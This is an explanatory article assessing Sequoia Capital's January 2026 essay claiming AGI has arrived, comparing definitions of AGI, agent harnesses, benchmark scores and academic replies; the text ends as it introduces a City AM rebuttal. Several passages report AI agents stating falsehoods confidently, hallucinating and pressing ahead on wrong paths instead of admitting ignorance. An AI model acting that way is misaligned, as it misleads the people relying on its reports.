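# Sequoia Capital's claim that "AGI is here, now"

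## What Sequoia published in January 2026

In the short essay *2026: This is AGI*, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, two partners at the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] is here, now." They meant AI agents that work on a task for a long time without supervision, and their first example was programs that write code. The blog climateerinvest (2026), in *Sequoia Capital*, reprinted the opening later that month and dated it 14 January 2026. Around the same time, Sequoia Capital featured the essay on its home page under both authors' names.

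A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies, hoping that a few will become very large. Don Valentine started Sequoia in 1972, and it invested early in Atari and Apple. *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia's steward* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that by late 2025 the firm managed $56 billion and had a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Grady had worked there since 2007, and in November 2025 the firm named him one of its two "stewards", its most senior role, so the essay came from the firm's leadership. Huang joined in 2018 after jobs in private equity and investment banking, according to Sequoia Capital's *MEET Sonya* (2019). She now invests mainly in AI. In her staff profile, Sequoia Capital's *Sonya Huang*, she writes that she works with OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

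### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, though there is no agreed definition beyond that. The novelist Robin Sloan contrasted it with systems built for one purpose, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted a week before Sequoia's essay came out. Sloan wrote that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each had a single job, whereas the scale of the training behind language models had, to everyone's surprise, produced something that wasn't limited to one. Sloan concluded, as Grady and Huang did, that AGI was here.

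A language model is a program that continues text. The chapter *Future of AI* in the textbook Deep Learning with Python describes how developers train one to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a body of text the size of the web. To predict well, the program has to learn a great deal about the subjects of the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it can write a command to delete a file but can't run the command.

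An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its commands, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a terminal for running programs. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness runs the request, adds the result to the model's input text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that the job is done or a limit on time or money stops it. A long-horizon agent can repeat this loop for many steps and still be working towards the original goal at the end.

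### A definition from investors

Grady and Huang open by recalling that, years ago, some leading researchers told them their objective was AGI. When the two investors asked for a definition, the researchers paused and said that each of them had their own, "but we'll know it when we see it". Grady and Huang write that the definition is elusive but "the reality is not".

This is an odd step, because if the experts cannot define AGI, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it has arrived, except by recognising it. The researchers had proposed just that, and Grady and Huang are in effect reporting that they have recognised it.

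They seem aware of the difficulty, since they next say they do not have "the moral authority to propose a technical definition of AGI". As investors, they study markets and founders, so they offer a functional definition, based on what a system gets done rather than how it works inside. They cite the question Don Valentine used to ask about any new technology, "so what?", and say that the answer lies in real-world impact. Their definition is "AGI is the ability to figure things out. That's it." In a note under the definition, they concede that such imprecise wording will settle no philosophical debate. They argue that someone who wants a job done cares that the AI figures it out and much less about how.

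Grady and Huang define AGI as the ability to figure things out. They accept, more or less openly, that poor results in the world can count against their claim but discoveries about the insides of these systems cannot, for instance that a model has no real understanding in some philosopher's sense. The definition also lacks a threshold, since even a crow that works out how to open a latch has figured something out. Grady and Huang do not specify which things an AGI must be able to figure out, how often it must succeed, or which human being it has to match.

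Grady gave two reasons for making the announcement anyway when he appeared on TBPN, a live technology talk show, on 16 January. The first was the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a technique as AI once it works and call it by its technical name, so the goal keeps receding. He wanted to "put a stake in the ground" before that happened again. The second was to issue "a call to arms for founders", who he thought already had enough technology to solve many real problems and should get on with it. Neither reason is a bad one. But a call to arms does not need a measured threshold, which may be why the essay has none, and its authors had some incentive to describe something close to AGI as AGI.

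### Knowledge, reasoning, iteration

Grady and Huang come closest to arguing for the definition when they compare AI with people. They write that a person who can figure things out has some baseline knowledge, can reason over it, and can iterate towards an answer. They then match each of the three to an AI technique and say when it arrived.

Knowledge comes from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Sequoia credits pre-training with "the original ChatGPT moment in 2022". On TBPN, Grady added that it gives models a kind of instinctive judgment as well as facts, and he thought it was no coincidence that the first popular products were good at answering questions and summarising documents.

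Reasoning comes from inference-time compute, the computation a model does after someone asks it a question. Sequoia dates this to late 2024, when OpenAI released a model called o1. Earlier chatbots began answering at once, whereas a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach and drop it. Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1* had already described the change in October 2024 as a move from "thinking fast" to "thinking slow".

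Iteration comes from long-horizon agents. Grady and Huang write that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and its rivals crossed "a capability threshold" in "the last few weeks". On TBPN, Grady spoke of the last couple of months and named Claude Code together with Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic launched in November 2025, according to the investment newsletter FundaAI. That would put the supposed arrival of AGI between November 2025 and mid-January 2026. Grady and Huang cite no test result that marks the crossing, and appear to have judged it from their own use and that of the founders they meet.

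The break between reasoning and iteration was also less sharp than the three dates suggest. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the early version of o1 could not use tools at all, while its successor o3 could use them in the middle of its reasoning. McGrew recalled that OpenAI had wanted this from the start, but it was difficult to build and took about six months. A model that can look something up or run a program and then continue reasoning is already doing a little of what the essay calls iteration. If the essay is right, models became able to keep this up for longer before going astray around the turn of 2026.

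The comparison with people shows that current systems have some form of each of the three elements, but not that they match the human version or that three elements are enough. Learning on the job is an obvious candidate for a fourth, since a new employee who makes a mistake in March usually won't repeat it in June. Huang more or less raised this herself when the hosts of TBPN asked how the announcement fitted with the view of prominent researchers that important ideas were still missing. She agreed that "absolute fundamental research" remained to be done, said she was excited by systems that learn from their own experience, and added that Sequoia was putting money into both camps. She defended the essay by arguing that even if research stopped, founders could build an enormous amount with what existed. That is quite possibly true, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the headline.

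In July 2024, Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, by the same two authors, suggested that a truly general intelligence may need a certainty in reasoning "that cannot be found in language". Eighteen months later, the pair described a language model with more thinking time and a good harness as functionally AGI. They may have changed their view in response to new evidence, since reasoning models appeared in between.

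### How an agent stays on a long task

Getting a model to work for longer is hard, partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The agent has to either become far more reliable at each step or detect and undo its mistakes. Grady and Huang credit two techniques with progress on this problem.

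One is reinforcement learning, which changes the model. During training, the model attempts a task, a checking procedure scores the outcome, and the model is adjusted so that whatever led to a good score becomes more likely next time. On TBPN, Huang summarized this as interacting with an environment, getting reward signals and improving. In the essay, she and Grady describe it more loosely as "poking and prodding" a model to maintain focus. For example, if a model is rewarded only when its finished program passes its tests, habits such as rereading an error message or abandoning an approach that isn't working get stronger, because attempts with those habits succeed more often. Nobody has to write these habits down as rules. The big research laboratories, which own the models, do this work.

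The other technique is harness design, which leaves the model as it is and compensates for its known weaknesses. The main weakness on long tasks is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few hours of commands and results will exceed that limit. Grady and Huang mention two remedies. In compaction, the harness has the model condense the record so far into a summary and continue from there. In a memory hand-off, one session stores notes on what it has finished and what remains, and a fresh session starts by reading them. A careless summary can drop a detail that matters later, so harness builders put a lot of effort into deciding what to keep. Grady and Huang assign this work to companies that build products on top of the models, and they name Manus, Claude Code and Factory's Droids as admired examples. Claude Code is an exception to this division of labour, since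 Anthropic makes both the model and the harness.

So what they call AGI is a combination of a model and the harness around it. On TBPN, Huang attributed the new abilities to both. At Sequoia's conference in April, she listed the ingredients of an agent as models, tools and harnesses, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*. A test of a bare model therefore misses part of what the claim is about, and the same model may do much better in one harness than in another. This combination may not last in its current form. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's platform for developers, argued on Sequoia's podcast, *Training Data*, that models would absorb the harness and that the rush to build separate harnesses would last about twelve months. Google sells models, so he has an interest in that outcome.

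### Hiring an agent

The rest of Sequoia Capital's essay is addressed to founders. Its practical test for AGI, which Grady and Huang credit to the investor Sarah Guo, is whether you can hire an agent. They write that you will "soon" be able to, but two sentences later they write that you can "hire" (their quotation marks) GPT-5.2, Claude, Grok or Gemini today. They then list specialised products and say that each "functions as" a particular professional, such as a lawyer or a chip designer.

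The test is meant to mark a change in what customers buy. Sequoia calls the AI applications of 2023 and 2024 "talkers". It says some were very sophisticated, but their impact was limited because a person still had to act on what they said. It says those of 2026 and 2027 will be "doers". On TBPN, Huang gave the example of a fault in a company's software. An ordinary monitoring product raises an alarm, and engineers then spend hours, sometimes a day, finding the cause. A doer would find the cause itself. Huang acknowledged that founders had been pitching this for years, but she thought the models had now become capable enough to do it.

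Grady and Huang expect people to go from consulting AI a few times a day to running several agents in parallel all day, so that workers manage a team that does the job they used to do. They ask founders which tasks in their field are held up by a shortage of sustained attention, and what their product should look like once customers delegate to it instead of chatting with it. They also ask whether the work is reliable, whether founders are "obsessively improving" their "agent harness", and whether they can charge for outcomes. They urge founders to plan for agents that will soon do a day's work, and say in their subtitle that dreams for 2030 have "just become possible for 2026".

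The claim that AGI is here fits awkwardly with what Sequoia says about how long agents can work. Early on, it says that generally intelligent people can work on their own for hours, fixing their mistakes as they go, and that generally intelligent agents "can do the same thing". Near the end, it tells founders that their agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". The first statement may describe the best agents and the second a typical start-up's, or the 30-minute figure may be lower because it counts only reliable work. Either way, half an hour is short for something that is supposed to have a person's persistence.

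In the other passage, after an invented example in which an agent finds a job candidate in 31 minutes, Sequoia concedes that today's agents are fallible. They can hallucinate, lose context, and "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". To hallucinate is to state something false as fact, and an agent that does so at step five may build the next fifty steps on it. Losing context is the memory problem that harnesses try to patch. Taking the wrong path is the most damaging of these failures for Sequoia's argument, because iteration, the ability that supposedly completed AGI, means noticing such a mistake and turning back. Sequoia replies that "the trajectory is unmistakable" and that the failures are "increasingly fixable". The essay gives no past or current failure rate, so a reader cannot tell whether agents take the wrong path one time in fifty or one time in three.

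### Four claims

"This is AGI" bundles together several assertions that could be true or false independently of each other. The essay makes at least four:

1. AGI exists now, in January 2026.
2. Long-horizon agents are what makes it AGI.
3. Agents already fill professional roles.
4. The length of the tasks that agents can complete is growing exponentially.

Whether AGI exists depends heavily on the definition. Two people could agree on everything Claude Code did in January 2026 and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because one defines AGI as the ability to figure things out and the other as an AI that matches a competent adult at nearly everything. The answer also depends on which systems are considered, since a model from the following autumn may be far better, but that wouldn't be evidence of whether AGI existed in January.

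Sloan thought AGI had arrived and saw the decisive step in the generality of language models themselves, though he doubted that anyone would ever know the exact moment. On that view, long-horizon agents are a useful application of something that was already general. Someone who considers learning from experience essential to AGI will object that agents still lack it. Sequoia's first example is also code, where an agent can run tests and detect errors within seconds. Iteration ought to be easier there than in hiring or litigation, where results may take months. If agents turned out to be persistent only where feedback is quick and easy to get, it would be hard to defend calling them "general".

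The claim that agents fill professional roles is the most ordinary of the four, because it is about current products and their customers. It could be false even if AGI exists, since companies are slow to adopt new technology. According to Sequoia Capital, Grady spoke at the April conference of a gap between what models can do and what the largest firms have deployed. The claim could also be true without AGI. A product that does one professional's job very well and nothing else is close to what people mean by narrow AI, so a list of such products supports the claim that AGI is here only if the same underlying models power them with little extra work.

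Finally, Grady and Huang make a claim about the rate of progress, which they say is exponential. They take the rate from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and extend the curve to tasks that would take a human expert a century. This claim doesn't depend on whether AGI had already arrived. Growth could continue at that rate even if the agents of January 2026 fell well short of AGI, in which case Grady and Huang were merely early, and progress could level off the next month without making those agents any less capable.

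### Superintelligence

Grady and Huang do not claim that superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people across the board, has arrived. Some writers expect it to follow quickly from AGI through a "takeoff", in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and progress keeps accelerating. On TBPN, two days after publication, the hosts raised the economist Tyler Cowen's point that much of the economy, such as health care, is slow to respond to software. Huang agreed that AGI so far existed only in the digital world. She did not think a fast, self-improving takeoff would happen without mastery of the physical world, and probably not even with it, because "the reality of life is really messy". She said, "I don't think we're at ASI," and added that the world was not at a takeoff moment "whatsoever". She and Grady wanted founders to stop waiting for AGI as a "quasi religious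 concept" and build with it.

Another partner, Stephanie Zhan, was already looking beyond AGI in a video titled "The Coming ASI Era", which appeared on the same home page as the essay. Huang writes in her current profile, which lists several investments from 2026, that "we're entering a takeoff moment", in which systems that learn continuously will outstrip those that do not. She may be using "takeoff" more loosely there than she did in January.

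## Whether the claim holds under different definitions of AGI

Sequoia Capital argues that AGI is the ability to figure things out, and that long-horizon agents have this ability and are therefore AGI. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the definition may not set a standard that a system could fail to meet, and people who define AGI differently may have no reason to accept it.

### Whether a system can fail the definition

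A system can plainly fail to figure something out on a single task, such as finding out why a company's program crashes. One test, ARC-AGI-3, comes close to Sequoia's wording. It is a set of unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the games' demands as novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) compares the test to working out how to use a new app without a tutorial. People scored 100%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 scored under 1%. GPT-5.4 came out in March, so the agents that Grady and Huang had in mind would presumably have done no better. Those scores were soon out of date. By August, Claude Opus 5 was "far ahead" of other models on the test, according to *August 2026*, a round-up by the marketing agency Green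 Flag Digital (2026).

Sequoia's definition doesn't settle whether a score under 1% would have refuted its claim in the spring. Its partners could argue that nobody pays an agent to play odd games, while a critic could argue that learning an unexplained game is about as pure a case of figuring something out as anyone could devise.

The ability also comes in degrees. An agent that finds the cause of nine crashes in ten has more of it than one that finds the cause of three. People can have an ability and still fail often, as when a striker who can score from thirty metres misses most of those shots. Sequoia can therefore admit that agents make mistakes without weakening its claim. Only a failure rate could count against the claim, and the essay does not give one.

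Having Sequoia's three ingredients (knowledge, reasoning and iteration) does not guarantee the ability to figure things out, because a system can have all three in too weak a form.

### Judging by results

Defining AGI by what a system gets done still has much in its favor. Alan Turing did something similar in 1950. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) recounts that he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game because "thinking" was hard to define. An employer choosing between two recruiters also looks at the people they have hired, without examining how their brains work. A definition based on results also remains usable when techniques change. A 2022 definition based on the size of a model's training run would not have accounted for o1, which improved by spending longer on each answer.

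But anyone who defines an ability by its results must specify which results count and how many are needed. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this objection mathematically. The paper rejects a number of one-sentence definitions, and the closest to Sequoia's is the universal problem solver. If the class of problems has no limits, it includes some that no program can solve, such as predicting for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the class is limited so that success becomes possible, the definition's meaning depends entirely on the limit chosen. The same objection applies to the word "things" in "figure things out".

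Majumdar's alternative is to write AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). An agent A counts as AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computation, time and tools. It must then meet nine conditions. The first, breadth, concerns a task τ drawn at random from μ:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The agent must score at least θ on the task with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here θ sets how well the agent must do, δ sets how often it may fall short, and μ sets how widely it must succeed. Sequoia gives no value for any of them. Another of the nine conditions is calibration, which means that an agent's confidence should match its success rate. Sequoia admits that its agents sometimes charge confidently down the wrong path, so they fall at least somewhat short of this condition.

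The central theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on a second, and puts all the weight on each task in turn. This is close to trivial, and a world with a single task does not test breadth. Majumdar's result about small changes is more useful. For example, an agent that may fail 5% of the time and currently fails 4% would no longer qualify if slightly more than 1% of its work were replaced with a task that it always fails. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but this overstates what the proof shows, because an agent whose failure rate is well under the limit would still qualify after such changes.

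Majumdar concludes that claims like "AGI is here" are undefined until someone names the tasks, and adds that human competence also depends on a particular environment. This doesn't make Sequoia's claim false. "Tall" means nothing without a comparison group, yet people use the word and understand each other. Sequoia's readers presumably fill in something like office work done on a computer, but they won't all have the same tasks in mind. A software founder may picture debugging and a hospital manager may picture running a ward, and each can be right about whether AGI has arrived for those tasks.

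### Paid work, levels and new skills

OpenAI's founding charter ties AGI to economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a definition that it describes as similar to the charter's. It defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains, at or above human level. This standard is stricter than Sequoia's because it specifies both how much of this work the system must be able to do and how well. It leaves open which humans to compare the system with and whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, the systems of January 2026 had little chance of meeting the definition, and Huang herself said that AGI so far existed only in the digital world.

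In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated AGI as still to come and reported that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years. They also showed that forecasts depend heavily on wording. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was later, 2116, because full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines.

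An economic test can mislead in the other direction. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. The example responds to a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that captures degrees of AGI better than any single threshold. It ranks systems separately by breadth and by depth, which is how their performance compares with people's in percentiles. According to Aguilera Briones, the leading language models were at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that matches what most people had previously meant by AGI. So under this scheme "AGI is here" was already true in 2023, well before long-horizon agents, but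 only in the weak, unsurprising sense that "Emerging AGI" existed.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs. He argues that a developer can get a high score on familiar tasks with enough training data. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. Aguilera Briones cites a best competition entry of 24% in 2025, on problems that people solve easily. Scores have risen quickly since then, and Green Flag Digital lists a verified result above 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-2, which predates the version released in March. A high score is weaker evidence of efficient learning once developers have had time to prepare for the test, which is one reason to keep making new versions.

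Psychologists call intelligence "general" because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same analysis on language models. On four benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. By this measure, AI became less general as it became more capable, because a good result in mathematics became a weaker predictor of good results elsewhere. The figures are weak evidence at best, since they rest on eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one. The common factor also describes a population of models, so it can't show whether any one agent is AGI.

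### A score out of 100

The most detailed definition comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most clinical intelligence tests, and divide it into ten domains worth ten points each. Only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

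| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 as tested could not process images or audio, so it lost 20 points, and it scored zero on reasoning about new problems. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 13 came from reasoning and mathematics and 10 from vision and hearing. The other seven came mostly from reading and writing, where GPT-5 could handle long documents and proofread carefully.

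GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories. The tests are simple tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday or applying a format its user explained earlier in the week. Memory storage counts for only ten points, less than a quarter of what GPT-5 is missing, so a perfect memory would have raised its score only to 67%. That surely understates the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but adding the scores doesn't reflect that limit. Multiplying the ten scores would give both models a total of zero and hide all the progress between them. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total, which seems the sensible solution.

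The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges, and they produce some strange results. The item closest to Sequoia's definition is "adaptation", in which the subject must work out an unstated card-sorting rule when told only whether each answer is right or wrong. GPT-5 failed this item, which is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

A harder disagreement with Sequoia is over what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "capability contortions" for tricks that use a strength in one domain to cover a weakness in another, such as feeding a model a huge amount of text because it can't remember, or giving it a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. The summaries and notes that a harness keeps for an agent are also such tricks. Sequoia counts them as part of the AGI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think they create an illusion of generality.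 People write things down too, so it would be unfair to rule out notes on principle. The better argument against the tricks is practical. They are expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If agents with good notes turn out to be able to do such work, much of the objection no longer applies.

Nobody has published a total for the models of 2026. In August the Hendrycks and colleagues website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original scores. Models improved in the meantime. On a general index of capability, Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 about 150, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) 155 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162, but nobody can convert those scores into points for memory or hearing.

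Four of the ten points for memory retrieval are for not hallucinating, and GPT-5 got none of them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives results on a test of factual recall for models current in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate must be a share of the questions it didn't get right, so on most of those it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 43% and 58%. If models that month still got none of those four points and none of the ten for memory storage, the rough ceiling on their scores was 86%. The actual top score was probably a good deal lower. It may have been much higher by late 2026, but it could not pass 90% without real progress in storing memories.

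### The comment in *Nature*

About three weeks after Sequoia's essay, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science reached the same main conclusion by a different argument. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They define it as competence across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), with strong performance within each (depth). In the University of California's account of the comment, Johnson writes that they don't think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design, or abilities beyond a human's.

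Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation of the kind Turing had in mind. Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human manages it. They hold that the leading models had met the first two.

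Their best argument is that it's only fair to judge models the way we judge other people. With people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. We go by conversation and problem-solving, often on weaker evidence than we now have from the models. They answer the complaint about missing thresholds by saying that any exact line would be arbitrary, but that we recognise clear cases without one. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

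This supports Sequoia's headline better than anything in Sequoia's own essay does, but it doesn't support Sequoia's reasons. Grady and Huang think AGI arrived when agents learned to keep working on their own. Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires autonomy, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked. If they are right, AGI was here before Claude Code could work on its own for long periods, and long-horizon agents are a way of using it.

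Philosophers raised objections within hours in the comments under the Daily Nous post. Daniel Story pointed out that the paper defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, almost all of which a system must be able to do, but then dismisses tasks involving a body as an anthropocentric demand, even though its own definition is anthropocentric. That objection seems fair. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and thought that an analogy with an oracle did little to show otherwise.

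Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to any purely functional definition. A look-up table that held a suitable reply to every possible input would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. So behaviour alone can't define intelligence, and when we infer intelligence from behaviour we should use everything else we know, including how the thing came about. This is a hard objection to answer as a point about the concept of intelligence. It matters less to Sequoia's claim, because Grady and Huang have already said they don't care how an AI figures things out, and a table that reliably found good job candidates would be worth paying for. But a buyer still has one reason to care how a real system works: it is a clue to how the system will do on tasks nobody has yet tried.

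Vannacci (2026) argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that the human mind is a black box but a language model is not. He says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. We can explain what language models do as the statistical prediction of text, so their behaviour gives us no reason to infer understanding. To establish AGI, he writes, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for. This standard is too strict, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does, so no machine could ever meet it. And if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, it would be odd to conclude that people had stopped being intelligent. Knowing how a model was trained is also far from knowing how it solves a given problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that the field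 does not understand why it succeeded.

The most substantial reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, part of which also appeared in *Nature*. They argue that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues lowered the standard to good test results. Test results can mislead because developers train for the tests, and because similar behaviour can have different causes. For example, pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else.

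Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This weakness matters to anyone thinking of hiring an agent. However, it supports the general thesis poorly, because unjustified confidence is a behaviour that a functional test would catch if it included enough doubtful cases.

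Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work. These claims describe the systems of early 2026 and need rechecking with each new generation. The argument that tests can't stand in for flexibility will stay relevant longer. But a few months earlier Marcus had endorsed a definition that consists of a long list of tests, so the dispute is partly about which tests are broad enough.

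Other critics doubted the question itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the comment's conclusion to functionalism, a theory of mind that one need not accept. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so its answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. A sympathetic reader, Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, kept the label "AGI" but qualified it with "jagged", the usual word for systems that do far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar. The business professor Ethan Mollick also uses the term "jagged AGI".

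### The definitions side by side

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under different definitions of AGI, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so the comparison is best read as a worked example.

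The table below applies the definitions discussed here to the systems of January and late 2026. "Source" marks a verdict stated or clearly implied in a named work, and "inference" marks one drawn from the evidence above. The two clearest "yes" verdicts for January come from definitions with no numerical threshold.

| Definition of AGI | January 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to figure things out | Source: yes (Sequoia Capital) | Inference: yes, with more room to spare |
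| Most economically valuable work at human level | Source: not yet (Sarma and colleagues) | Inference: undecided without evidence from workplaces |
| "Competent AGI" in the 2023 levels | Source: not reached, on 2024–25 evidence (Aguilera Briones) | Inference: undecided without a fresh ranking |
| 100% across ten cognitive domains | Source: no, 57% for GPT-5 (Hendrycks and colleagues). Inference: at most 86% for newer models | Inference: no, unless models can store new memories |
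| Efficient learning of new skills | Source: not shown, on 2024–25 evidence (Aguilera Briones) | Inference: closer, but undecided |
| Breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Source: yes (Chen and colleagues) | Inference: yes |
| Robust competence in unfamiliar situations | Source: no (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Inference: undecided, since the January verdict rests on older models |
| Abilities that rise and fall together | Source: yes, but weakening, for models up to December 2025 (Krakauer) | Inference: unknown without newer data |
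| Competence relative to stated tasks and resources | Source: undefined until someone states them (Majumdar) | Source: the same |

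## Single cases offered for and against

### A hire in 31 minutes

Grady and Huang illustrate the ability to figure things out with an example, but they don't measure it. In the example, a founder asks an agent to find a developer relations lead, someone who promotes a company's product to programmers through talks, writing and social media. The founder wants a person whom senior engineers would respect and who "actually enjoys being on Twitter".

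In Sequoia Capital's example, the agent starts on LinkedIn with people who hold the right job title at competing companies, and gets hundreds of profiles. Titles don't show who is good at the job, so it goes to YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. It looks these people up on Twitter. Half have inactive accounts or only repost their employer's articles, but a dozen have real followings. The agent then checks who has posted less over the last three months, since a drop can mean someone is losing interest in their job, and three names remain. One has just announced a new role, and another runs a company that has just raised money. The third works at a firm that recently laid off marketing staff, has 14,000 followers, and gave her last talk on the exact area the founder's company works in. The agent drafts her a friendly email. The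 search gives the founder "a shortlist of one" and takes 31 minutes.

The example illustrates the definition well. The agent drops job titles once they prove uninformative, and it tries YouTube next without being told to. But Grady and Huang do not name the agent, the founder or the candidate, or say that the search took place, and the story reads as invented. They also do not say whether the candidate was suitable, answered the email or was hired.

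Some of the agent's reasoning is also rather weak. The founder wanted someone who enjoys Twitter, and the agent chose among people who had been using it less. People go quiet online for many reasons, such as a new baby or a busy quarter. The agent also notes that the candidate hasn't updated her LinkedIn page in two months, which is almost no evidence that she wants to leave, because many contented employees don't update theirs for years. It never tests these guesses. It notices only the dead ends that a quick look-up can reveal, and it would have to ask the candidate to learn whether she wants to leave.

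Even a real success would be weak evidence without a count of the failures. Suppose an agent completes a search like this one time in ten, and its makers run it twenty times and publish the best result. They would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one success to publish. In a useful trial, the agent and human recruiters would work from the same fifty briefs, hiring managers would rate the shortlists without knowing who produced them, and researchers would check six months later who got each job.

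### Lewis Liu's reply

Eight days after Sequoia's essay came out, the London business newspaper City AM published a reply based on cases against its claim. Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, called the announcement "both deeply useful and profoundly dangerous".

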